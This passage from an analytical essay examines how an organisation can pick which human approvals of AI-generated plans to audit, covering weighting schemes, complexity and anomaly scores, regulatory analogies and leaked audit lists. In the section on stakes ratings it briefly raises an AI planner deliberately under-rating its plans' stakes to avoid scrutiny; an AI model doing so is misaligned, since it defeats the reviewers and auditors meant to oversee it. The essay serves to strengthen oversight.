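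Inverse-probability weighting works well when the audit probability is roughly proportional to the quantity the organisation wants to add up, and badly when the two are unrelated. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, retell a fable by the statistician Debabrata Basu that illustrates the bad case. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one, and sensibly proposes to weigh Sambo, who is of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw that gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and splits the remaining 1% equally among the other 49. Inverse-probability weighting is unbiased here, but its estimates are absurd. If Sambo is drawn, the estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the largest elephant, is drawn, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

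The Hájek estimator, one of several ways to make such estimates less variable, divides the weighted number of failures by the weighted number of audits instead of by the known number of approvals. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that it is slightly biased but often closer to the truth. It would hardly help here, since by a rough calculation it lowers the standard deviation only from 8.7 to 8.5 points. The estimate is so variable because the organisation audits only three or four routine approvals out of 700, and no formula can make up for the missing audits.

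Another remedy, from *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018), is to treat every probability below a chosen threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, a routine failure would count as 50 instead of 205, and the typical error of the estimate would fall by about half. But the estimated failure rate would average 4.4% when the true rate is 7%. An organisation reporting on its own safeguards should be wary of a correction that makes it look better than it is. It would do better to raise the actual audit probabilities of routine plans, for example by choosing a share of the audits uniformly at random.

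### Neyman allocation

If the organisation mainly wants a precise estimate, it can divide its audits between classes using the standard solution, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Each class gets a number of audits proportional to N × S, where N is the number of approvals in the class and S is the standard deviation, within that class, of the quantity the auditors are measuring. Larger classes get more audits, and so do more varied ones, because auditing many similar approvals adds little precision.

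For the failure rate, each audit result is 0 or 1, so S is √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.40 for high-stakes plans, 0.30 for medium and 0.22 for routine. Multiplying S by the size of each class and scaling to 40 audits gives the middle column below. For exposure, each result is either zero or the plan's full stakes, so S is 100, 10 or 1 times as large.

| Class of plan | Proportional to class size | Neyman, for the failure rate | Neyman, for exposure | Average under stakes weighting |
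|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 2 | 3 | 28 | 24 |
| Medium | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Routine | 28 | 25 | 2 | 3 |

The best allocation for the failure rate is almost the same as dividing the audits by class size, and reduces the variance by only about 4%. The best allocation for exposure is close to weighting by stakes. An allocation that is nearly ideal for one is poor for the other, so an organisation can't choose the optimal allocation until it has decided which to measure.

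Neyman's formula also assumes that an audit costs the same in every class, as *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) points out. High-stakes plans may well be longer and take more hours to audit. If costs differ, the number of audits in each class should be proportional to N × S divided by the square root of the cost per audit, so a class whose audits take four times as long should get half the audits it would otherwise have.

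A more serious difficulty is that S depends on the failure rates, which the organisation is trying to find out. *TS-Neyman* (2026) addresses this by updating its estimates of the spread after each result and adjusting where the next sample goes. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) uses predictions of which transactions are misstated. Good predictions can steer the sampling directly, and the method learns to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the actual errors. Comprehension auditors could treat predicted failure rates in the same way, but with 40 results a quarter they would learn slowly.

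### Approvals that always get an audit

Some plans have such high stakes that weighting would give them a probability above 100%. Suppose that one of the 50 high-stakes plans has stakes of 1,000 instead of 100. The row of stakes is now 9,100 units long and the interval is 227.5, so the formula gives this plan a probability of 440%. The auditors therefore audit it with certainty and divide the remaining 39 audits among the other 999 approvals. The other high-stakes plans still have a 48% chance each, so guaranteeing one audit barely lowers their chances.

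This is standard practice in public auditing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of projects supported by EU funds, requires auditors who use monetary unit sampling to examine every item larger than the selection interval, with narrow exceptions. They can also use professional judgement to add other items to this group. Neyman allocation can also lead to auditing every item in a class. If the invented organisation had 80 audits, the allocation for exposure would assign 55 of them to the high-stakes class, which has only 50 approvals. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) describes the solution, which is to audit all 50 and recalculate the allocation for the rest.

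A plan approval that is certain to be audited has a weight of 1/1, so it represents only itself and adds no sampling error. Auditing it with certainty also spares the organisation from having to explain, after a disaster, that the largest plan of the quarter went unaudited by chance. The disadvantages are that the reviewer knows the audit is coming and that people may split plans to stay under the threshold for certain audits.

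### Risk-based internal audit at AI developers

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar logic to whole areas of an AI company. The internal auditors list the company's main risks and rank them by likelihood and impact. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and consider auditing the controls along the way. They then concentrate their work where residual risk, the risk left after existing controls, is highest. An illustrative audit plan allots 100 days to tests of a model's cyberattack capabilities and 80 to incident response.

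Unlike stakes weighting, these rankings combine the size of a harm with its likelihood. They also lead to much smaller differences in attention. Gomez and colleagues report that, by professional custom, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Their illustrative risk register rates the theft of a model by a foreign state at 15 and employees' misuse of an unreleased model at 8. Such ratings put risks in order, but a risk rated 15 isn't necessarily about twice as bad as one rated 8. If the invented organisation rated its plans 3, 2 and 1 instead of 100, 10 and 1, and used the ratings as weights, it would find 105 units of exposure per quarter instead of 500. To get the benefits of stakes weighting, an organisation has to estimate losses, however roughly, on a scale where 100 means 100 times as much as 1.

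Residual risk is also a misleading guide for comprehension audits because human approval is one of the controls that reduce it on paper. If auditors assume that approval works, a dangerous plan with a named reviewer looks well controlled and moves down the list, even though the audit is meant to test whether approval works. Auditors should rate the stakes as if nobody had reviewed the plan.

Bodkin and colleagues would leave more to auditors' judgement, giving them considerable discretion within the audit budget to choose contributions for their importance or novelty, among other reasons. Auditors could then use knowledge that no score captures. But an approval chosen by judgement has no known audit probability, so its result cannot enter a Horvitz-Thompson estimate unless the auditors assign it a probability of 1 and let it represent only itself.

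### Where stakes ratings fail

Asking an AI is the easiest way to rate the stakes of thousands of plans, and the planner already has the details of each plan. But a planner that misjudges its task may also misjudge the stakes. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, the same error makes the plan dangerous and the rating low. Suppose that five of the 50 high-stakes plans receive ratings of 1 and that the reviewer misunderstood one of the five. Auditors would have about a 0.5% chance of examining that approval, so they would find such a failure roughly once in 48 years. A planner could also give its plans low ratings deliberately to avoid scrutiny.

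The organisation can reduce the problem by basing the rating on facts that the planner doesn't control, such as which systems its credentials can reach, how much money it can spend and whether a tested backup exists. A second AI model could also rate the plans, but it may miss the same risks as the planner, especially if it is given only the planner's description. Auditors should record their own estimate of the stakes in every audit, even for routine plans, to find out how often the ratings are too low.

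Independent raters can still miss a danger that is hard to see. A plan to "remove unused storage" may delete the only copy of a customer archive. The reviewer approves it because it looks like housekeeping, and a rater gives it a low stakes rating for the same reason. In the fictional experiment system of Bodkin and colleagues, aborted runs could outrank finished ones because of a rule for filling in missing scores, which does not sound high-stakes. The most important failures to find may therefore have some of the lowest audit probabilities. Rating plans by the worst outcome their access would permit catches more of these cases, but if most plans run with broad access, most will get high ratings and the weights will barely change which plans are audited. Stakes weighting works best in organisations that already restrict what each plan can access.

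Some risks arise only from a combination of plans. Suppose 60 routine plans each give one more program permission to read one more database. Each plan is harmless on its own and has stakes of 1, but together they allow anyone who breaks into the weakest program to reach the payroll, with a potential loss of 500. Under stakes weighting, auditors have a 25% chance of examining at least one of the 60, compared with 91% under uniform selection. Uniform selection does little to solve this, however, because an auditor who examines one of these approvals will probably find that the reviewer understood a small and sensible change. All 60 reviewers could pass without anyone understanding the combined effect.

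To catch this kind of risk, the organisation has to audit related plans as a group. Bodkin and colleagues define a research contribution by its purpose and effect, whatever its size, so one contribution can include hundreds of code changes or simultaneous agent runs. The organisation could likewise group plans that serve one goal or alter the same system within a quarter, and rate each group as a whole. With stakes of 500, the group of 60 plans would exceed the selection interval and would certainly be audited. The organisation would also have to name someone responsible for understanding the whole group, so that the auditors have someone to examine. Grouping depends on someone noticing that the plans are related, which is hard to automate. When Anthropic rated its million agent actions, it could only rate them one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

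Stakes weighting also treats approvals as separate events, but reviewers form habits. In the invented organisation, an average reviewer approves 28 routine plans, ten medium ones and two high-stakes ones per quarter. Suppose that skimming the routine plans makes the reviewer ten percentage points more likely to misunderstand each high-stakes one. The habit would then add 20 units of exposure per quarter, compared with only 1.4 units from misunderstanding the routine plans themselves. Routine approvals would therefore matter much more than their own stakes suggest. Yet under stakes weighting, an average reviewer has to explain a routine plan only about once every seven quarters.

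It isn't clear how far such habits carry over. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that routine approvals reduce attention within a session, but users' greater readiness to reject plans suggests that they don't treat every request alike. Anthropic's usage data are also ambiguous. New users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so at least some of them have replaced some approvals with interruptions. An organisation could look for carried-over habits among its own reviewers by comparing each person's results on routine and high-stakes plans, but it would need far more than three or four routine audits a quarter.

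## Weighting by complexity and anomaly scores

Stakes weighting ignores the chance that the reviewer misunderstood the plan. Complexity and anomaly scores are meant to predict that chance. A complexity score rates how hard a plan is to follow, and an anomaly score rates how unusual the plan, or the reviewer's handling of it, is compared with past cases. An organisation can make an audit more likely as either score rises, or weight audits by the score multiplied by the stakes. The benefit depends on how well the score identifies comprehension failures.

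### Measuring complexity

The easiest measure of complexity is length in steps, words or lines of code. It can mislead, because a plan that renames one variable in 4,000 places is long but trivial. Another measure is how many other systems, files and earlier plans the plan depends on. Programmers also use cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate routes through a piece of code, and a plan full of "if this fails, do that" would score high. Novelty is how little a plan resembles earlier ones, for instance one minus its similarity to the closest plan that the same reviewer has approved. It also depends on the reviewer, since a database migration may be routine for one person and new to another.

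The best evidence on such measures comes from experiments with program code. In "Automatically Assessing Code Understandability", Simone Scalabrino and colleagues had 63 students and professional developers read short pieces of Java. According to *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026), participants first said whether they understood a piece of code and then answered questions that tested whether they did, which produced 444 evaluations. Scalabrino and colleagues compared the results with the code's length and cyclomatic complexity, the readability of its comments, and the developer's experience. They concluded that none of these measures could accurately represent understandability, according to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020). Other researchers reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and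 found significant but small correlations.

A small correlation between complexity and failure does little to help auditors find failures. Suppose the invented organisation divides its 1,000 approvals into a more complex half and a simpler half, and the correlation is 0.1. The failure rate would be about 9.6% in the complex half and 4.4% in the simpler half. If the auditors drew all 40 audits from the complex half, they would find 3.8 failures on average, one more than under uniform selection, but would miss all 22 failures among the simpler plans.

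Later work has not produced a clearly better measure. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* tested a score from the code-checking tool SonarQube that counts branches and loops and adds more for nested ones. It compared the score with reading time, correct answers, people's own ratings and physiological signs of effort. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023) points out that the test did not show whether the score correlates more strongly with understanding than other complexity metrics do.

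These experiments probably understate how much length matters for plans, because they used only short pieces of code. Plans can run from three lines to thousands, and nobody can absorb a 30,000-word plan in ten minutes. Extreme length is therefore a reasonable warning sign, even if moderate differences in length predict almost nothing.

### Simple plans that reviewers wrongly feel sure of

Complexity scores work worst for plans that look easy. For example, a two-line plan might "apply the standard 30-day deletion rule to all regions". The reviewer knows the rule, approves the plan in 15 seconds and sincerely believes they understood it, but doesn't know that a court has ordered the company to keep some records in one region. The plan is short, has one dependency and resembles dozens of earlier ones, so it scores low on every complexity measure.

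Many of the comprehension failures that survive to approval may come from reviewers who felt sure they understood the plan, because reviewers who feel lost can ask for help first. Suppose reviewers at first misunderstand 20% of complex plans and 8% of simple ones. They notice three quarters of their misunderstandings on complex plans but only one quarter on simple ones, and they clear up whatever they notice before approving. The failure rates among approvals are then 5% for complex plans and 6% for simple ones. Complexity weighting would direct audits toward the plans with the lower failure rate, even though complex plans are harder to understand.

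Asking reviewers how confident they are does not solve this, because if low confidence raises the audit probability, reviewers who are confident but wrong get less scrutiny. Scalabrino's experiment recorded what people claimed to understand and then tested them, and *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* treats the tested answers as the more reliable measure. Deep auditors could also record confidence before testing, by asking for a rating before the first question. After a few years they would know which kinds of plan reviewers misunderstand while feeling confident.

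Measuring the reader's effort has a similar limit, since it doesn't show whether they understood. *NRevisit* (2025) proposes dividing code into invisible regions and using an eye tracker, or even an ordinary camera, to count how often a programmer returns to each one. The counts had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort as measured by electrodes on the scalp. This is a far stronger result than any for the static measures, and it is specific to the person reading. But an expert who grasps a plan at once and a reviewer who skims it without understanding it both show little effort.

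### The cost of auditing complex plans

Even if complexity predicts failure well, complex plans take longer to audit, because the auditors have to understand a plan before they can examine anyone on it. Suppose a quarter of the invented organisation's plans are complex, with a failure rate of 16% and 90 hours per audit. The rest are simple, with a failure rate of 4% and 30 hours per audit. These figures fit the organisation's overall failure rate of 7% and its average of 45 hours per audit.

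| How the auditors spend 1,800 hours | Audits | Failures found | Failures found if auditors miss a quarter of those on complex plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex plans only | 20 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Uniform selection | 40 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Simple plans only | 60 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Complex plans fail four times as often as simple ones here, but concentrating on them finds only 14% more failures than uniform selection. Verdicts on complex plans are also less reliable, which the last column takes into account. An auditor who only half understands a complex plan may accept a fluent wrong answer. If that happens with a quarter of the failures on complex plans, the advantage disappears. An auditor may also fail a reviewer who was right. Bodkin and colleagues set a target for their pilot that preparation should fit the time allowed in 90% of audits, and concentrating on complex plans would make that target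 harder to meet.

An organisation that wants to find failures should compare failures per hour of auditing, which is the failure rate divided by the hours an audit takes. This gives 1.8 failures per 1,000 hours for complex plans and 1.3 for simple ones. If complex plans also have higher stakes, multiplying by stakes can give them a large advantage, but most of that advantage comes from the stakes.

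If the aim is to measure the failure rate, the Neyman rule adjusted for audit time applies instead, and the number of audits n in each class should be proportional to N × S / √c, where c is the hours per audit. The square root arises because one more audit reduces a class's sampling variance by about N²S²/n², and audit hours are best allocated when an extra hour gives the same reduction, N²S²/(c × n²), in every class.

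In the example, S is 0.37 for complex plans and 0.20 for simple ones, a ratio of 1.87. The costs differ by a factor of three, and the square root of three is 1.73. These two effects almost cancel, so the best audit probabilities are 4.2% for complex plans and 3.8% for simple ones, both close to a uniform 4%.

### Unusual plans and unusual reviewing

An anomaly score can measure how unusual a plan is or how unusual its review was, and auditors should keep the two separate. A plan is unusual if, for example, a planner that normally edits five files proposes to edit 300, or asks for a permission it has never needed. The reviewer has less experience with such a plan and is more likely to misunderstand it, but may also slow down because it looks odd. Many unusual plans also deserve attention because the planner may have gone wrong, but that calls for checking the plan, which takes much less time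 than a deep audit of the reviewer.

Unusual reviewing behavior bears more directly on whether the reviewer understood the plan. A reviewer might approve a 3,000-word plan after 20 seconds, ask no questions, leave the attached code unopened, or approve 15 plans in the last ten minutes of a shift. Such behavior can be innocent, since the reviewer may have discussed the plan in a meeting or helped write the request behind it. A long reading time doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the plan, because it may have been left open over lunch.

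If most reviewers skim, an anomaly score based on departures from the average will flag the few who read carefully. Auditors can avoid this by comparing each review with a fixed standard, such as the time needed to read the plan. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word plan takes 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approved it in 20 seconds without having seen it before did not read it, however many colleagues do the same.

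Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of evidence about human attention. Auditors would collect most of them from logs of people's exchanges with AI agents. Each kind has a rough counterpart in plan approvals.

| Metric | What it would record in AI research | A possible warning sign in a plan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions were, and whether they maintained or changed them | A one-line request led to a 40-step plan that nobody amended |
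| Interaction depth | How far people questioned, investigated and redirected the agent | The reviewer asked the planner nothing |
| Inspection | How often and how long people looked at the agent's output | The reviewer approved the plan in seconds |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documentation was, and how much people revised it | The planner's summary contains an error that the reviewer left in place |
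| Review | How often and how quickly people reviewed the agent's code, and how much they commented | The reviewer wrote no comments |

Bodkin and colleagues present these as hints about where to look. Neither stable nor declining metrics prove whether people understand the work, and no known threshold separates those who do from those who don't. Nobody has yet checked the metrics against audit results, so any weight an organisation gives to reading time or unasked questions is a guess.

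### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues did collect data for the review metric. They studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they enter a project, in the open-source AI work of 224 organisations. The sample contained 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026, by which time at least 17% showed traces of AI.

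Among pull requests without detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but this gap vanished when contributors were weighted equally. By June 2026, though, reviewers were writing only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests without detected AI use, and 36% as many on those with it. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the share with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout.

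Bodkin and colleagues read the fall in comments as a sign of reduced attention, but part of it may have a simpler cause. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough calculation because it combines a median with an overall average. AI tools may also have caught the small faults that people used to comment on. Under either explanation, the same human effort now has to cover far more code, which is not very reassuring, but it doesn't show that reviewers understand less of what they approve.

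In these data, a record of whether somebody reviewed each pull request would have missed the change, because it would have looked healthy throughout, at least outside the automated accounts. An anomaly score that compared each reviewer with colleagues in the same quarter might also have missed it, because comments fell almost everywhere.

### What a good score would find

Suppose the invented organisation has a score that flags 70% of its failures and 10% of its sound approvals. It flags 49 of the 70 failures and 93 of the 930 sound approvals, so 35% of the 142 flagged approvals are failures. Forty audits drawn at random from the flagged approvals find about 14 failures, compared with 2.8 under uniform selection and 6.3 under stakes weighting. The other 21 failures are among the 858 unflagged approvals, which the auditors do not examine.

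The benefit shrinks quickly if the score is less accurate.

| Failures flagged | Sound approvals flagged | Approvals flagged | Share that are failures | Found in 40 audits | Failures without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 142 | 35% | 13.8 | 21 |
| 50% | 20% | 221 | 16% | 6.3 | 35 |
| 30% | 30% | 300 | 7% | 2.8 | 49 |
| 20% | 30% | 293 | 5% | 1.9 | 56 |

A score that flags failures and sound approvals equally often does no better than uniform selection, and it exempts 700 approvals from audit. The score in the last row does worse than uniform selection, which could happen if careful reviewers are unusual. The organisation can't tell from the score alone which row applies.

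A good score also works better combined with stakes than alone. If flags are equally accurate for every class of plan, the 14 failures found using the score alone have about 250 units at stake, half the stakes covered by stakes weighting, because most of the flagged plans are routine. The score flags only 11 high-stakes approvals, and seven of those are failures. The auditors could examine all 11 and use the other 29 audits on unflagged high-stakes approvals, finding about nine failures with 920 units at stake. Or they could use the 29 on flagged medium-stakes plans and find about 20 failures with 830 units at stake. Auditing only high-stakes approvals without a score finds eight failures with 800 units at stake, so adding the score helps a lot if the organisation wants to find many failures, but only a little if it cares only about exposure.

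### Workplace inspections in the United States

Regulators have tested predictive targeting at a much larger scale than any comprehension audit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year the agency surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to visit. The study used this random selection to compare workplaces assigned to inspection with similar ones that were not, across 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010.

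On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is encouraging for comprehension auditors, because it is easier to predict where losses will occur than how much an audit will reduce them.

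The predictions used facts such as past injuries, industry, working hours and earlier inspections. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues tested whether a model trained on part of the randomised sample also worked outside that sample. Among workplaces that OSHA had not assigned to inspection, the model's predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries in the rest of the randomised sample and 70% outside it. Targeting also gave similar benefits when they trained the models on 2001–2006 data and applied them to 2007–2010.

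This check was possible because workplaces report their injuries whether or not an inspector comes. Comprehension auditors have no comparable data, since nobody knows whether a reviewer understood a plan until somebody examines the reviewer. OSHA also had years of injury records for each workplace, while most reviewers in the invented organisation will have had a handful of audits after a year.

A score can also do well on the recorded measure and still miss important risks. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules, and misses firms that report inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions have not yet seriously hurt anyone. A reviewer who habitually approves plans without reading them, but whose plans have so far turned out well, resembles the last kind of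 firm.

### Tax audits in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a field experiment in Senegal. Tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audit programme in their usual way, and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, which detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. Even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

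*How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper, describes the design. The score combined discrepancies and anomalies. Discrepancies were conflicts between a firm's tax return and other records, such as declared turnover lower than its customs data implied. Anomalies were differences from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight because an anomaly might reflect only bad management or a bad year. They used a simple formula that inspectors could follow, partly because they had too few past audit results to train a machine-learning model well.

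The size of the gap is uncertain. In 2022, with partial data, Bachas and colleagues found about the same rate of evasion for both methods. In another version of the later abstract, they put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reproduced all its main tables and figures, so the 47% follows from the data and the code. Bachas and colleagues never found, in any version, that the algorithm detected more evasion than the inspectors' own choices.

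One reason may be that the algorithm gave too little weight to size. In the 2022 analysis, the firms that inspectors chose reported revenues 50% to 80% larger than those the algorithm chose, because the algorithm treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk. At equal evasion rates, larger firms yield more money. Comprehension auditors would make the same mistake if they selected approvals by the likelihood of failure and ignored the stakes.

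Another reason was that the inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen and could decline to open them. Deep auditors may behave similarly if a score selects plans they consider dull. Under the screening rule of Bodkin and colleagues, they could drop many of these plans during preparation. To test a score fairly, an organisation must require auditors to complete the audits it selects, and should preferably hide from them why it selected each approval.

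The experiment also suggests which signals to look for. In the 2022 analysis, the algorithm was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms for which it had third-party records, and less likely at firms without them. For plan approvals, the equivalent is a record that neither the planner nor the reviewer wrote. If the planner's summary mentions two databases and the access log lists nine, or if the reviewer ticked "I have read the attachments" without opening them, the discrepancy is a stronger clue than an unusual length or an odd hour. Such discrepancies could also catch some of the simple-looking plans that complexity scores miss.

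A study in Italy was more optimistic, perhaps because it had richer data. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns and audits of all the country's sole proprietors. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Their proposal leaves most audits unchanged, so it still uses the inspectors' knowledge. The invented organisation could similarly replace its four least promising audits each quarter, but it would first have to identify them.

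### Learning only from audited approvals

The Italian study also faced the selective labels problem, because its training data came from taxpayers whom people had chosen to audit. A model learns to predict failures from past cases with a known outcome, or label, and only audited approvals have one. If earlier auditors mostly examined long plans, a model trained on their results will have little data on which to base predictions about short ones. Testing it on further audits of long plans will not reveal the problem, because the test cases also lack short plans.

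The organisation can partly correct for this by applying inverse-probability weights to the training cases, provided that every plan had some chance of being audited. The correction fails when auditors chose plans by judgement. Suppose an auditor picked several short plans because their reviewers had sounded unsure of them in a meeting, and most of those reviewers failed the audit. The data does not record the meeting, so the model learns that short plans are high-risk.

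If the model is then used to select the next audits, its errors can perpetuate themselves. Suppose two teams each approve 500 plans a quarter, and both have a true failure rate of 7%. In the first quarter, auditors examine 20 approvals from each team and, by luck, find three failures in team A and none in team B. A gap of at least three failures, in either direction, will occur about one time in nine. If the organisation now sends all 40 audits to team A, it will find another 2.8 failures there on average and none in team B, which seems to confirm the choice. Using failure rates instead of counts helps only with team A's estimate, which will drift down towards 7%, while team B's stays at 0 out of 20 because its approvals are no longer audited.

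Somebody might notice this with two teams, but a model that uses dozens of features, such as plan type, time of day and the reviewer's department, can score many different groups as low risk after a few lucky results. The loop gets worse if reviewers in a neglected group find out and relax, because their failure rate will then rise without anyone measuring it.

The model should therefore account for how much evidence supports each prediction. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the size and uncertainty of predictions affect which taxpayers an authority should audit. If two groups of plans both have an estimated failure rate of 5%, but the first estimate is based on 200 audits and the second on two, the organisation learns far more from another audit in the second group.

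At this scale, it takes a long time to find out what a score misses. If the organisation used 20 of its 40 audits on the 858 unflagged approvals in the earlier example, it would find no failures in about six quarters out of ten. A clean result would be compatible with the good score in the first row of the table and with much worse ones. Uniform selection finds only about 11 failures a year, too few to train a model with more than one or two predictors. For the first few years, a simple formula that people can inspect and criticise is probably safer than machine learning.

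To learn faster, the organisation needs an outcome that it can observe for every approval, as OSHA could with injuries. Scores on a short quiz might be more useful than plan failures, which are rare and miss the many misunderstood plans that turn out well. Reviewers would answer three or four questions about the plan straight after approving it, in a quiz of the kind Scalabrino and colleagues gave their participants. If the organisation gave the quiz after 200 randomly chosen approvals a quarter, it would get five times as many results as from deep audits, for both flagged and unflagged approvals. A quiz is a much weaker test than an expert examination, and a reviewer could ask an AI for the answers, so the organisation would still need the deep audits to establish how far it can trust the quiz results.

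## What happens when the selection can be predicted

The comparisons so far assume that reviewers and planners behave the same way whichever selection rule the auditors use. But people who know where auditors look will change what they do. How much this damages the audits depends on what those people know and how much the rule leaves to chance.

### The rule, the score and the draw

Leaks can expose the rule that sets the audit probabilities, the score a particular approval gets under that rule, or the draw, which is the list of approvals the auditors will examine.

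Reviewers may hear the rule from a manager or infer it from past audits. They see the score if the approval screen shows a red "high risk" label, and once they know the rule they can often estimate it. They may learn the result of the draw if somebody sees the list early, or if a plan that should have started stays on hold. The table shows what a reviewer in the invented organisation could work out from each leak.

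| What the reviewer knows | Auditing the 40 highest scores | Random draw weighted by stakes | Uniform random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Only plans that look dangerous get audits | Plans that look dangerous are more likely to get audits | The chance is 4% |
| The rule and the score | Almost exactly which plans will get audits | The chance is 48.8%, 4.9% or 0.49% | The chance is 4% |
| The draw | Exactly which plans will get audits | Exactly which plans will get audits | Exactly which plans will get audits |

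### A fixed list and a random draw

Suppose the auditors rank the quarter's 1,000 approvals by stakes and examine the top 40, with ties going to the earlier approval. The same scores always produce the same list, so a reviewer who knows the rule can predict an audit from the plan's approximate score and the lowest score that made the list last quarter. Predictions will sometimes be wrong for plans near that cut-off, but most plans are far from it. A routine plan has no chance of being audited, so its reviewer can skim it and never have to explain it. In the example, the 960 approvals outside the top 40 include 62 of the 70 comprehension failures.

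With a random draw, the organisation could publish the rule, the software and every score, and a reviewer would still learn only the probability of an audit. The outcome depends on a random number that is unrelated to the plan and need not be generated until after the approval. Studying past audits doesn't help either, because after ten quarters of uniform selection the next approval still has a 4% chance of being audited. Cryptographers rely on the same principle when they publish how a cipher works and keep only the key secret.

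This protection is complete only when every plan is equally likely to be audited. Under stakes weighting, a reviewer who knows the rule knows that a routine plan has a one in 205 chance of an audit. An average reviewer who skims all 112 of a year's routine plans has a 58% chance of never having to explain one, compared with 1% under uniform selection. A 0.49% chance of an audit still allows inverse-probability weighting, but it may feel close to zero to a reviewer deciding how carefully to read, depending on the consequences of failing an audit.

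Until 2005, small businesses in Italy that adopted stricter accounting standards were known to have a particularly low chance of a tax audit. The government ended this in 2006. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, found that the businesses most likely to see the change as an increase in their audit risk then reported higher profits and turnover.

### Leaked inspection lists at KPMG

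One of the best-documented leaks of an audit selection happened in financial auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, typically uses confidential analysis to choose which of their audits to examine, and it keeps the list secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, one of the largest firms, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted, describes what KPMG did next.

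In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the topics inspectors would focus on, and the criteria the PCAOB had used to choose the audits.

The list came too late to be of much use because KPMG had already locked the workpapers, the files that document an audit, for all but two of the audits on it. Apparently nobody changed any workpapers. But Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare answers for the inspectors. He also gave the selection criteria to an outside consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 selections. The SEC did not report how accurate the predictions were.

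KPMG soon obtained actual inspection selections as well as predictions. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned a former colleague now at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but professional standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. During that time, head-office staff reviewed the workpapers for seven banks on the list and sent the audit teams proposed revisions. To hide the purpose, a partner told colleagues that the work was a routine part of a programme covering 35 banks.

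The inspection results improved greatly. KPMG had often drawn criticism for its audits of banks' allowances for loan losses, but the 2016 inspections produced no comments on the general allowance. The PCAOB singled out two of the seven audits as unusually good work. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) reports that Whittle, the partner who oversaw inspections at KPMG, worried that if the firm could not get the next list, the deficiencies might return and would be hard to explain.

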